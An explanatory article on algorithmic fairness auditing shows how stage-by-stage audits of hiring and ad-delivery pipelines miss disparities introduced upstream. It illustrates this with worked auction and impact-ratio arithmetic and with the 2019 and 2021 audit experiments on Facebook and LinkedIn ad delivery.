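# Why auditing one component misses harms introduced by upstream optimization stages

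## How an opportunity reaches a person in stages, and what an audit of one stage sees

Many automated systems work in stages to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Each stage selects, ranks, scores or changes what passes to the next. A pipeline is the full sequence of stages, even when different organizations run them. In hiring, for example, a platform shows a job advertisement to only some people. Some of those who see it apply, software sorts the applications, and a manager interviews a few of the remaining applicants.

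An auditor can check such a system one stage at a time or as a whole. A component audit takes one stage's inputs as given and judges only what that stage does with them. For example, it might check whether the software passed women as often as men among the people who applied. An end-to-end evaluation compares the final outcome with everyone the pipeline could have affected at any stage. The two can give opposite answers about the same system, because earlier, or upstream, stages may have removed people before the audited stage could judge them. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proves that naive auditing can miss systematic unfairness of this kind, but the arithmetic of a single job opening is enough to show the basic effect.

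### One opening, seven stages

Suppose a logistics company wants to hire warehouse supervisors and advertises the job on Facebook, which Meta owns. Seven stages lie between the decision to advertise and a job offer.

| Stage | Who controls it | What it is tuned for |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The employer, within the platform's limits | An audience the employer can hire from |
| Ad review | The platform | Keeping ads within policy |
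| Auction | The platform | Total value to users and advertisers |
| Delivery over the whole campaign | The platform | The result the advertiser asked for, such as clicks, within the budget |
| Application | The job seeker | The job seeker's own prospects |
| Automated screening | The employer, often with a vendor's software | Often, agreement with recruiters' past choices |
| Interview | The employer's managers | A good hire |

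No row in the table has equal access for men and women as its target. The stages' different owners also matter. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) argue that one reason to study pipelines is that completely different parties, with different goals, may be responsible for each decision.

At the targeting stage the employer writes the ad, chooses a picture and picks an audience. It also sets a goal, a budget and a bid strategy, the main choices in Meta's *Bidding* documentation. The eligible audience is everyone who meets the targeting criteria, so the platform could have shown any of them the ad.

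Employers have limited control over who their job ads target. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* requires job ads in the United States to target all genders and ages 18 through 65 and over. Any circle the employer draws on the map must have a radius of at least 15 miles. Employers also can't use lookalike audiences, which the platform assembles from people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* policy forbids targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code in the United States and Canada. An auditor who checks the gender targeting of a US job ad on Meta will therefore find it neutral, because the platform allows no other setting.

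The ad then goes through review. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, mostly automated tools check it before it starts to run, typically within 24 hours. The review may cover the ad's images, text, targeting information and linked web page. It screens for forbidden content, including discriminatory content, but does not determine which eligible people will see an ad that passes.

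### How the auction picks a winner

The platform makes that choice through ad delivery, its selection of which users in the advertiser's chosen audience see the ad. Each time a person scrolls toward an ad slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose audiences include that person, which are far too many to score carefully. Meta (2024) describes how its Andromeda retrieval system cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, which larger models then rank. An ad removed at this stage never enters the auction, so the auction's records will not list it among the losing ads.

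The ads that survive compete on a score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the action it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the model draws on behavior such as clicking ads, engaging with pages and installing apps. The quality score reflects feedback from people who viewed or hid the ad, along with warning signs such as sensationalized language. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate gives roughly what one showing of the ad is worth to the advertiser. Meta's engineers sometimes write this product as a single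 term. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adds a "quality bid" to an "advertiser bid" that stands for the money value of one impression.

In an invented example of how the formula works, the logistics company bids $5 for a click and a shoe shop bids $2. Ana and Ben are both in the eligible audience for the job ad, and they are equally likely to click on the shoe ad.

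| User | Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Job | $5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Ana | Shoes | $2 | 4% | 0.01 | **0.09** |
| Ben | Job | $5 | 2% | 0.01 | **0.11** |
| Ben | Shoes | $2 | 4% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Ana gets the shoe ad, although the shoe shop bid less than half as much as the employer. The system is meant to work this way, and Instagram, Meta's other large ad platform, tells its users that the highest bidder doesn't always win. Ben gets the job ad. The employer treated Ana and Ben identically, and they saw different ads entirely because of a prediction about who would click.

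The auction also magnifies small differences in predicted rates. The job ad beats this shoe ad whenever its predicted rate is above 1.6%, so a user at 1.7% sees the job ad and a user at 1.5% does not. In real auctions this cutoff varies, since the rival ads change from one slot to the next. Still, if predictions are slightly lower for women than for men, women's share of the ad's audience can fall by much more than the gap in the predictions.

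The job ad can lose even when the predictions for Ana and Ben are the same. Suppose both are 2%, but the shoe shop bids $2.75 for Ana because women buy more of its shoes. The shoe ad now scores 0.12 for Ana, and the job ad loses again with 0.11.

Meta set out to remove features that use or appear to identify protected characteristics, such as sex or race, from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada. An auditor could confirm the removal and still know little about who sees the ads. Meta acknowledges that even when targeting and features seem neutral, competition and differences in people's interests or activity could affect how ads are distributed. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) had already measured such effects on Facebook ads, including job ads, in *Discrimination through optimization*.

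The employer can see little of this. Advertisers on Meta generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them. Imana and colleagues note that Meta's models control all three values in the formula, including the bid, and that advertisers cannot see them. The platform may also disregard a bid from an advertiser that has just won an auction for the same user, and it may spread the budget evenly over the campaign. Ali and colleagues found the exact mechanisms poorly documented.

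### Five thousand men and five thousand women

Suppose the supervisor ad runs to completion with an eligible audience of 5,000 men and 5,000 women. Its reach, the number of different people who see it at least once, is 2,000 men and 500 women.

Reach is not the same as impressions, the number of times the ad appears, counting repeats to the same person. If every man saw the ad once and every woman saw it four times, each group would account for 2,000 impressions. A report that counted impressions would then show perfect balance, while 4,500 women had never heard of the job. Imana and colleagues raise this objection to fairness targets that count impressions. (Exposure is a looser word for the same territory: how much chance of being seen a system gives to a person, item or message.)

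Women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 20% of the people who saw the ad. This 30-percentage-point gap is skew, the difference between a group's share of those who saw something and its share of a comparison population. An audit has to state the comparison population because the skew depends on it. If the eligible audience had been 20% women, the same 500 women and 2,000 men seeing the ad would show no skew.

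Of the people who see the ad, a tenth in each group apply. The screening tool then selects a fifth of each group's applicants for interview.

| | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 5,000 | 5,000 | |
| See the ad | 2,000 (40%) | 500 (10%) | 0.25 |
| Apply | 200 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Pass screening | 40 (20%) | 10 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Whole pipeline | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) | 10 of 5,000 (0.2%) | 0.25 |

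The percentages are selection rates, meaning the share of a group entering a stage, or a whole pipeline, that gets through. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For the screening tool it is 20% over 20%, or 1.0, the best possible value. For the pipeline it is 0.2% over 0.8%, or 0.25.

An auditor the vendor hires to examine the tool would receive data on 250 applications and 50 passes, and would correctly report a ratio of 1.0. Better statistics would not change the result, because the vendor's data has no record of the 4,500 women who never saw the ad.

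### Why the ratios multiply

The 0.25 in the bottom row is the product of the three ratios above it, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write W₀ for the number of eligible women, W₁ for those who see the ad, W₂ for those who apply and W₃ for those who pass screening. Then

W₃/W₀ = (W₁/W₀) × (W₂/W₁) × (W₃/W₂)

because W₁ and W₂ cancel. The same holds for men, with M in place of W. Dividing the women's line by the men's gives

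end-to-end ratio = delivery ratio × application ratio × screening ratio

and a longer pipeline just adds factors.

Because the stages' impact ratios multiply, a pipeline can have a low overall ratio even when no single stage looks bad. A common rule of thumb in American employment practice treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose delivery, application and screening each have a ratio of 0.85, which clears that threshold. The ad reaches 40% of men and 34% of women, 10% of those men and 8.5% of those women apply, and the screening tool passes 20% of the male applicants and 17% of the female applicants. The overall ratio is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.61, so if equal numbers of men and women start, about 25 women pass screening for every 40 men. Even two such stages would give a ratio of 0.72, below the threshold. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, three equal stages would each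 need a ratio of about 0.93, and seven would each need about 0.97.

Multiplying the stage ratios gives the end-to-end ratio only if every stage compares the same two groups in the same order. This condition is easy to break without noticing because the impact ratio, by convention, divides by the rate of the most selected group, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose women see an ad at half the men's rate, apply at the same rate as men, and then pass screening at twice the men's rate. Two auditors, one at each unequal stage, would both report an impact ratio of 0.5. Multiplying those gives 0.25, but the true end-to-end ratio is 1.0 because the two differences cancel. The error can be avoided by dividing the women's rate by the men's at every stage, even where the result exceeds 1.

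The product rule can also fail when stages define "qualified" differently. Bower and colleagues derived the rule for a measure that compares only qualified people, and they had to assume that "qualified" means able to do the job at both stages. But a screening stage may look only at résumés. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who could all do the job apply, but only 80 of the men and 40 of the women have a strong résumé, perhaps because nobody taught the others how to write one. The screener passes every strong résumé, and the interviewer hires half of each group. Each stage has a ratio of 1.0 among the people it counts as qualified, but the company hires 40 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.5. The disparity comes from the résumé stage, which passes women who can do the job at half the rate of men who can.

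People can also apply without seeing the ad. Suppose 150 eligible women who never saw it hear of the job from friends, so that 200 women and 200 men apply, and 40 of each pass. Equal numbers of eligible women and men are now selected, although delivery was as skewed as before. The chain of stage rates no longer describes what happened, because most of the women who applied never saw the ad.

### Fair to whom, and at which stage

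An auditor of the supervisor job could ask whether the screening tool is fair to the people who reach it, whether the pipeline is fair to the people who were eligible, or which stage created the gap. In the example with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, the screening tool is fair, the pipeline is not, and the delivery stage created the gap. Each question needs different evidence, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

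If the employer tried to make up for the skewed delivery by having the tool pass 25 of the 50 women and 25 of the 200 men, the pipeline's ratio would become 1.0, leaving aside whether the law would allow it. Although the tool closed the gap, it would now fail an audit of its own stage, because it would pass 12.5% of men and 50% of women, an impact ratio of 0.25.

Bower and colleagues describe the opposite case. A company has 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority, equally qualified on average, and plans 20 interviews and 2 hires. It interviews minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, then hires the minority applicants it interviewed at a third of the majority's rate. On average it hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, the same proportions as in the applicant pool. Someone who audited only the interviews would see a strong effort to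 help minority applicants.

A fix at a later stage is also limited by how many people reach that stage. If the ad had reached only 100 women and 10 had applied, no setting of the tool could have selected 25 women to interview. This is why Bower and colleagues stress getting the first stage right.

The tool's own clean result depends on who applies. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, and the platform happened to show the ad only to women with unbroken work histories. The 50 women who applied pass at 20%, the same rate as the men. Then the platform corrects its delivery, 2,000 women see the ad, and 200 apply, half of them with a career break. The tool passes 20 of the 100 women without a break and 5 of the 100 with one. Its impact ratio drops from 1.0 to about 0.63, even though the software hasn't changed.

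Whether the pipeline is fair to eligible people depends partly on what eligibility means. Timmaraju and colleagues point out that an advertiser's targeting can be read as a qualification, so that everyone inside it deserves an equal chance, or as a rough sketch of who might be interested. On the second reading, some of the gap might reflect real differences in interest. Meta argues this with the example of younger people who click more on certain job ads and so see more of them, though it adds that such differences can reflect or amplify existing disparities. An evaluation that starts from the eligible audience also takes the employer's targeting as given, so it will miss people whom the employer left outside its 15-mile circle. Detecting that exclusion would require starting from a wider population, such as everyone within commuting distance.

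To find the stage that introduced the gap, an auditor needs counts of the people who pass from each stage to the next. No one party is likely to have all of these counts, because the platform knows who saw the ad and the employer knows whom it hired. Ali and colleagues noted that Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown of delivery by age, gender and location but not by race, so an employer could not simply look up the racial makeup of its own ad's audience.

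Even a full set of counts shows only where people dropped out, not why. If the ad's picture showed only men, women might see the ad as often as men do but apply half as often. The gap would appear at the application stage, which the job seekers control, even though the employer caused it by choosing that picture before the ad ran. The employer could test whether the picture caused the gap by running two versions of the ad, identical except for the picture, to the same audience at the same time.

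## The 2019 Facebook experiments on who is shown an ad

Before 2019, journalists and regulators looking for discrimination in online advertising mostly examined whom advertisers chose to target. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook's tools let housing advertisers exclude Black and Hispanic users, and in 2017 it found that advertisers could still exclude Black users. Five lawsuits followed, and in March 2019 Facebook reached a settlement that barred advertisers of jobs, housing and credit from targeting users by age or gender (ProPublica, *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers*, 2019).

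On March 28, 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a *Charge of Discrimination* against Facebook that addressed more than ad targeting. The charge distinguished an ad's eligible audience from the "actual audience" that Facebook selects from it. HUD alleged that Facebook considered sex, and close stand-ins for other protected traits, when selecting the actual audience. The charge described no experiment that tested this allegation.

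Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published experiments six days later. They kept the targeting the same for every ad and measured who saw each one. Their results apply to Facebook's system as it was then, and the company has since changed how it delivers job and housing ads in the United States.

### Same audience, same budget, same hours

The researchers worked as ordinary advertisers and spent more than $8,500. In each experiment they ran a group of ads with the same audience and bidding strategy and varied one feature, such as the picture. They ran the ads at the same time because men and women may use Facebook at different hours. They gave most ads a budget of $20 a day, ran them for about six hours and chose link clicks as the goal. Every two minutes they collected Facebook's figures on how many men and women each ad had reached.

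The researchers targeted many of the ads at audiences built from random phone numbers. They generated 20 lists of a million valid North American numbers each, and Facebook matched about 220,000 users on each list. Using separate lists kept the team's ads from bidding against each other for the same people. The researchers also repeated some experiments on all adult Facebook users in the United States and saw equivalent skews.

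Ali and colleagues claimed skew only when two ads, running at the same time and targeted at the same audience, reached different mixes of people. An uneven audience for one ad was not enough. An advertiser who uploads a list with equal numbers of Black and white people may not get an equal audience, because some people on the list have no matching Facebook account. When Imana and colleagues tested Meta's later correction, their lists were evenly split, but the matched accounts averaged 43% Black and 57% white.

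### Reading race from a map

Facebook gave advertisers no figures on race, so the researchers inferred it from location, which Facebook reported by media region (a group of counties that receive similar broadcasts). They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race, to build two audiences. The first contained white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and the second swapped the regions.

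| Media regions | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington; Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte; Greensboro; Greenville–Spartanburg; Greenville–New Bern | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

If an ad aimed at audience A reached someone in Raleigh, that person was almost certainly a white voter from the list, and if it reached someone in Charlotte, a Black voter. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were traveling, and the team could not assign a race to those viewers. This proportion barely changed from ad to ad, so it is unlikely to explain differences between them.

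The method's weakness is that race and place coincide within any one audience. Suppose an ad interests people around Charlotte more than people around Raleigh, whatever their race, and 60% of its viewers live on the Charlotte side. Its viewers would appear to be 60% Black with audience A and 40% Black with audience B. Averaging the two gives the correct figure of 50%, so the team ran its housing ads on both audiences. It ran its job ads on a single larger audience, with about 900,000 white and 892,000 Black voters arranged as in audience A, so regional tastes could explain some of the racial differences between the job ads' viewers. The gender figures came directly from Facebook and do not have this problem.

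### How much could be chance

An ad reaches only a sample of the people it could have reached, so two ads with identical delivery rules would still differ a little. Ali and colleagues put a 99% confidence interval around each share:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, such as the share of men, n is the number of people reached, and z is 2.576 for a 99% interval. The team credited the method to the statisticians Agresti and Coull, who recommended it, but statisticians now usually call it the Wilson method, according to *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST. The more common formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), can give a lower limit below zero. The Wilson limits stay between 0% and 100%, which is useful when an audience is nearly all men or nearly all women.

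Counts from a later European replication illustrate the formula. For *Automated discrimination* (2020), the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch advertised truck-driving jobs on Facebook in Germany, targeting only by location. The ad reached 4,864 men and 386 women, so n is 5,250 and p is 0.9265. The correction z²/2n is 0.0006, and the term after the ± sign is 0.0093. Dividing by 1 + z²/n, or 1.0013, gives limits of 91.7% and 93.5% men. A childcare ad that AlgorithmWatch ran at the same time reached 258 men and 6,456 women, which gives an interval of 3.3% to 4.5% men.

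Intervals that do not overlap mean that the two audiences differ significantly. Overlapping intervals do not prove that they are the same, so Ali and colleagues also ran a difference-of-proportions test:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In this formula, p is the share of men in both audiences combined. For the two German ads, dividing the difference of 0.888 by 0.00912 gives a Z of about 97, which is above the team's significance threshold of 2.576. With thousands of viewers per ad, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The intervals account only for chance, so they would not reveal a systematic error, such as mistaking a regional difference in taste for a racial one.

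### Why a small budget reached fewer women

In the simplest experiment, the team varied only the daily budget, running the same ad several times each at $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the low end of the budget range and less than 45% at the high end. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ad targeted all US users and −0.73 when it targeted the random phone lists.

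The team ran this experiment to test an idea from Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), which reports a trial of a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). The ad ran in 191 countries and targeted men and women alike. Men received about 2.5 million impressions and women about 2.0 million. The gap was largest at ages 35 to 44, where men received 45% more.

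Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, at an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131%. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men. The number of women reached did not depend on how a country scored on women's schooling, employment or legal equality, which counts against the idea that the system had learned local prejudice.

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women cost more to reach, although they paid about 12 cents a click for both sexes. They had set one maximum bid for everyone, which hid the difference because their ad lost the auctions that would have cost more. So they collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each age and sex. The average suggestion was 45 cents, and suggestions for women averaged about 5 cents more than those for men. Women who clicked on a separate online retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something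 in their shopping carts, which may explain why other advertisers would pay extra to reach them.

This is the same effect as the shoe shop outbidding the employer for Ana, but on a large scale, and it also explains the budget result. A $1 budget goes to the cheapest showings, more of which are to men, while a $50 budget can afford more of the auctions for women. According to an old Facebook help page cited in HUD's charge, the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men if opportunities among them were cheaper and more plentiful.

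Similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also appeared more often to men than to women. The gap ranged from 66,243 impressions for men against 52,363 for women on Twitter to 9,595 against 1,560 on Instagram, the only one of these platforms where men were known to click more. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe any of the auctions, and they called their evidence on rival bids suggestive rather than conclusive. The budget experiment strengthened that evidence, because changing only the budget changed who saw the ad.

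The researchers argued that publishing the delivery code would not have helped a regulator foresee the gender gap, since the code would have shown only an effort to keep advertisers' costs down. That effort led to a gender gap because of prices that came from other companies. The researchers also tried the obvious remedy of running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Facebook rejected the ads because its policy against discrimination barred job ads aimed at one gender, so a rule written for the targeting stage blocked a repair at the delivery stage.

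### Pictures that no one could see

Price cannot explain why two ads with equal budgets reach different people. To test the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues wrote one ad about bodybuilding and one about cosmetics and gave them identical settings. The bodybuilding ad's audience averaged over 75% men and exceeded 80% in some runs. The cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% women.

The team then reduced both ads to a link and a blank picture. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding link and 40% for the cosmetics link. Adding text or a headline made little difference, but adding the picture restored almost the whole gap. When the researchers paired each picture with the other ad's words, the skew shrank but did not disappear, so the picture had the largest effect, though not the only one.

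The gap appeared at the start of each run, before many people could have reacted to the ads. In another test, the team let both ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so viewers' responses to the new pictures probably did not cause the reversal.

That left the possibility that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself. To check, the team took five pictures that stereotypically appeal to men and five that stereotypically appeal to women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The copies looked like white squares on a Facebook page, which the researchers confirmed by sending the ads to themselves, but software that read the files could still recover the pictures.

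They ran all 20 versions alongside five truly blank images, with the same words and link throughout.

| Audience | Stereotypically male pictures | Stereotypically female pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random phone lists | 43% men | 39% men |
| All US users | 58% men | 44% men |

The invisible copies reached the same mix of men and women as the visible originals, within the margin of error. Among the invisible pictures alone, the male and female sets reached significantly different mixes, with a Z value over 10 when the audience was all US users. The gap was larger for that audience, which fits the team's prediction that a bigger pool gives the system more options for who sees an ad.

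Viewers saw only a white square, so they could not have responded to the football or the rose in the image. This is strong evidence that Facebook classified images automatically and used the classification to decide who saw an ad. It does not show how the classifier worked or where its associations came from. Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the study, told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook probably predicted clicks from users' past reactions to similar ads.

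### Lumberjacks, cashiers and houses for sale

The team next ran ads for 11 kinds of job, each linked to real listings. Every job had five versions with different stock photos: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with no people. All the ads ran for 24 hours and targeted the same North Carolina voters. Since every job used the same range of photos, the race or sex of the person pictured cannot explain the differences between jobs in who was shown the ads.

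| Job advertised | Who saw the five ads combined |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |
| Janitor | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Eleven jobs make 55 pairs, and with that many comparisons a few would look significant by luck. The team therefore divided its 1% significance threshold by 55, so a difference counted only if one at least that large would occur by chance less than about 1 time in 5,000. Most of the differences were still significant.

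The housing ads varied in whether the home was for rent or for sale and whether it was cheap or luxurious. Their audiences showed little skew by gender, but the estimated Black share ranged from 51% for cheap houses for sale to about 72% for luxury rentals. The team also ran a generic ad that linked to Google's home page, and its audience was about as heavily Black as that of the luxury rentals. Compared with that baseline, the ad for cheap houses was the outlier, because its audience had a smaller Black share. Someone who expected an even split would have approved that ad and worried about the one for luxury rentals.

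The Intercept reported a much wider range from the study's first version, in which some housing ads reached over 85% white users and others over 65% Black users. That version also varied whether the picture showed a Black or a white family. The published version left the families out and ran every ad on both mirrored audiences, and the range narrowed from about 50 percentage points to about 22. The later figures are safer to cite, although the two sets of ads differ too much to tell how far geography inflated the earlier ones.

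### Rival bidders and real interests

Competition from other advertisers for particular groups, such as white men or Black women, can't explain why different job ads reached different audiences. The ads ran at the same time, targeted the same people and had the same budget, so they faced the same outside competition. If Facebook had ignored what the ads were about, that competition could still have skewed the audience, but in roughly the same way for every job. Instead, the lumber ads went mostly to men and the cashier ads mostly to women. The difference had to come from how the system scored the ads, which in the auction formula means the predicted chance of a click or the quality score.

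Competition still matters. The budget experiment shows that prices skew delivery on their own, and this skew can add to or offset the skew from click predictions. Alan Mislove, who led the research, told Northeastern University that skew might persist even if Facebook stopped tuning job and housing ads for relevance, because the auction would remain. An audit that found no skew in the click predictions would still need to examine the prices.

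The objection that skewed delivery reflects user interest is harder to dismiss. If men click on ads for lumber jobs more often than women do, a system built to find clicks will show those ads to more men. Ali and colleagues ran ads for lists of albums, and the audience was 80% white for country, 45% white for a general list, and 13% white for hip-hop. They granted that these differences could result from relevance prediction working as intended.

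The transparent images rule out viewers' reactions to those particular pictures as the cause of the skew, but it could still reflect accurate predictions based on years of earlier clicks. The 2019 study did not measure how many men and women wanted each job or were qualified for it, so its results do not show how much of the lumber ads' 90% male audience reflected real differences in interest. Later researchers designed paired ads to control for qualifications.

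Choosing who sees an ad based on group averages can exclude people who differ from their group, even when the averages are accurate. A woman who wants to work at a lumber yard may never see its job ad because other women have not clicked on similar ones, and neither she nor the employer will find out. Ali and colleagues pointed out that users could delete some of the interests Facebook had inferred about them but could not control its inferences about what didn't interest them.

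Ads are also sometimes shown less to the group known to be more interested in them. Women saw the STEM ad less than men, even though they clicked on it more often. In late 2019, ProPublica found that the Muslim Public Affairs Council's ad for a congressional internship reached an audience that was 73% men, although far more women than men apply for the internship. One campaign is weak evidence, and ProPublica could not see the council's targeting choices, but the case shows why an employer should not assume that a skewed audience matches the people who want the job.

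Ali and colleagues concluded that the strong skew in their small set of ads made skew likely in real employers' ads too, but they did not claim that Facebook showed all lumber jobs mainly to white men. They also did not treat every skew as wrong, since a cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women has few legal consequences, while a job ad that does so may be legally discriminatory. They measured only two categories each for gender and race, so they did not record skew affecting anyone else.

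The European replication suggests that the effect was not limited to North Carolina or to the jobs the team chose, but it may not extend to every platform. On Google, the gender mix of AlgorithmWatch's ads never differed by more than 20 percentage points, and in Germany the truck-driving ad had the highest share of women in its audience. However, Google required a manual limit on bids, so the two platforms' results are not directly comparable.

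In its statement to The Intercept, Facebook did not contest the findings. It said its changes to targeting were a first step and that it was examining delivery. Ali and colleagues argued that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more, because an employer who can't narrow the audience leaves the platform to decide more of who sees the ad.

By the end of 2019, there was some evidence that job ads could still reach skewed audiences under the new targeting rules. Researchers at Northeastern and the nonprofit Upturn, working with ProPublica, ran untargeted job ads to a demographically representative audience through Facebook's restricted system. An ad for artificial intelligence jobs reached 66% men, and one for supermarket jobs reached 72% women. Dolese Bros., an Oklahoma construction supplier that said it would gladly hire more women as drivers, used the same system for a recruitment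 video. More than 20,000 people saw it, and 87% of them were men. The company had targeted interests that it thought would appeal to drivers, which may account for part of the gap. But Mislove told ProPublica that Facebook gave advertisers no way to request a balanced audience.

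## Paired job and college ads that separate qualifications from platform choices

The 2019 experiments by Ali and colleagues compared ads for different kinds of work, which left Facebook a possible defense. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the audience had logging experience, a system designed to find suitable applicants would show the lumber ad to more men. That explanation might be acceptable under US law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discriminatory job advertising but allows advertisers to show a preference based on "bona fide occupational qualifications", which *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes as requirements necessary to carry out the job. It is unclear whether Title VII covers ad platforms, but if it does, a platform could argue that its skewed delivery reflected differences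 in qualifications.

The three researchers designed an audit to test that argument. They ran ads for the same kind of job at two employers, one of which employed a much larger share of women. Because the two jobs require similar qualifications, differences in qualifications should not cause one ad to reach more women than the other.

### Two employers, one kind of job

The auditor first has to find suitable pairs of employers. Imana and colleagues chose three.

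| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff, perhaps 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewelry stores) |

Some of these figures are rough, since the one for Domino's comes from a British pay-gap report and the sales figures describe whole industries. But the method requires only a real difference that the platform's models could have learned from past behavior. A badly chosen pair would make the audit more likely to miss skew, but no more likely to find skew that isn't there.

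To build an audience, the researchers drew six lists of roughly 790,000 to 955,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, each about half women. Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad. LinkedIn reported only their counties, so the team adapted the location method from the 2019 race experiments. Each list contained only men from one half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, with the halves swapped in three of the lists. About 12% of the names matched LinkedIn accounts, leaving 98,000 to 113,000 people per list. Using several lists also kept a platform from applying what it learned about people's responses in one run to the next run.

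Both ads in a pair then ran at the same time to the same list, each with a $50 budget for one day. The ads used neutral wording and a picture of the company's logo or office, and linked to real openings in the same area. The team chose the "conversion" objective, which has the platform look for people likely to act on the ad, assuming most employers would choose it too. All the ads ran in February 2021.

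The comparison works even though the auditor cannot see who was online. The two ads have the same audience, similar requirements and the same hours, so women make up the same share of the qualified people online for both. If the platform adds no skew of its own, women should also make up the same share of each ad's viewers. The test statistic is the same Z as in 2019, but Imana and colleagues counted a difference as significant when Z exceeded 1.96, the threshold for 95% confidence.

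### Results on Facebook and LinkedIn

The team ran each pair on three lists per platform. It then repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which is meant to show the ad to as many people as possible.

| Job | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 of 3 runs skewed | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
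| Sales associate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached a higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a higher proportion of women than the Nvidia ad. These differences matched the gender makeup of each company's workforce. For the sales jobs, the Z-statistic was 11 or more.

Most of the runs remained skewed even when the researchers asked only for reach, and Imana and colleagues attribute the remaining skew to the platform. The gaps shrank, however, so an employer's choice of objective probably adds to the skew. These results bear on who is responsible, because a platform might say that it merely found the likely applicants the advertiser asked for. It might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for content that others publish.

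The audit answers the qualifications defense better when the paired jobs match more closely. Delivering pizza and delivering groceries are very similar jobs, but selling cars and selling jewelry may require different product knowledge, and Nvidia and Netflix may want different kinds of engineers. Like the 2019 experiments, the design does not separate bias from real differences in interest. Imana and colleagues accept this limitation because interest is not a qualification, and they argue that the law may forbid a platform to act on predictions of interest even when doing so increases engagement.

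### What the LinkedIn result can show

LinkedIn's clean result is less informative than it looks, because few people saw the ads. The team published full LinkedIn counts for one of its lists, where each ad received 454 to 907 impressions. LinkedIn hid any county where an ad had two or fewer recipients, which removed 31% to 44% of the impressions and left 305 to 512 per ad with a known gender. Applying the Z formula to those counts gives the smallest gap that would have been significant.

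| Job | Women's share of viewers | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's 49.2%, Instacart 54.5% | 6.5 points |
| Software engineer | Nvidia 52.7%, Netflix 53.1% | 6.2 points |
| Sales associate | Leith 52.5%, Reeds 46.4% | 7.6 points |

The Instacart ad's audience had 5.3 percentage points more women than the Domino's ad's, which is the direction the researchers predicted. With so few viewers, Z was only 1.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +12 points, so this run is compatible with either no skew or a substantial one.

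Repeating the test mainly helps detect large gaps. If LinkedIn's true gap for drivers had been 10 points, the chance that three runs of this size would all miss it would be below 1%. If it had been 3 points, all three would miss it about 60% of the time. The LinkedIn runs therefore make a large skew between these employers unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

The two platforms' Z values also don't fairly measure how much their skews differed. Z grows with the number of viewers as well as with the gap, and some of the study's ads reached several thousand people. Facebook reported gender directly, but on LinkedIn the team matched people by first and last name alone and then inferred gender from the county. A man on the list might match a namesake in the other half of the state, whom the auditors would count as a woman. Random errors like this shrink the measured gap.

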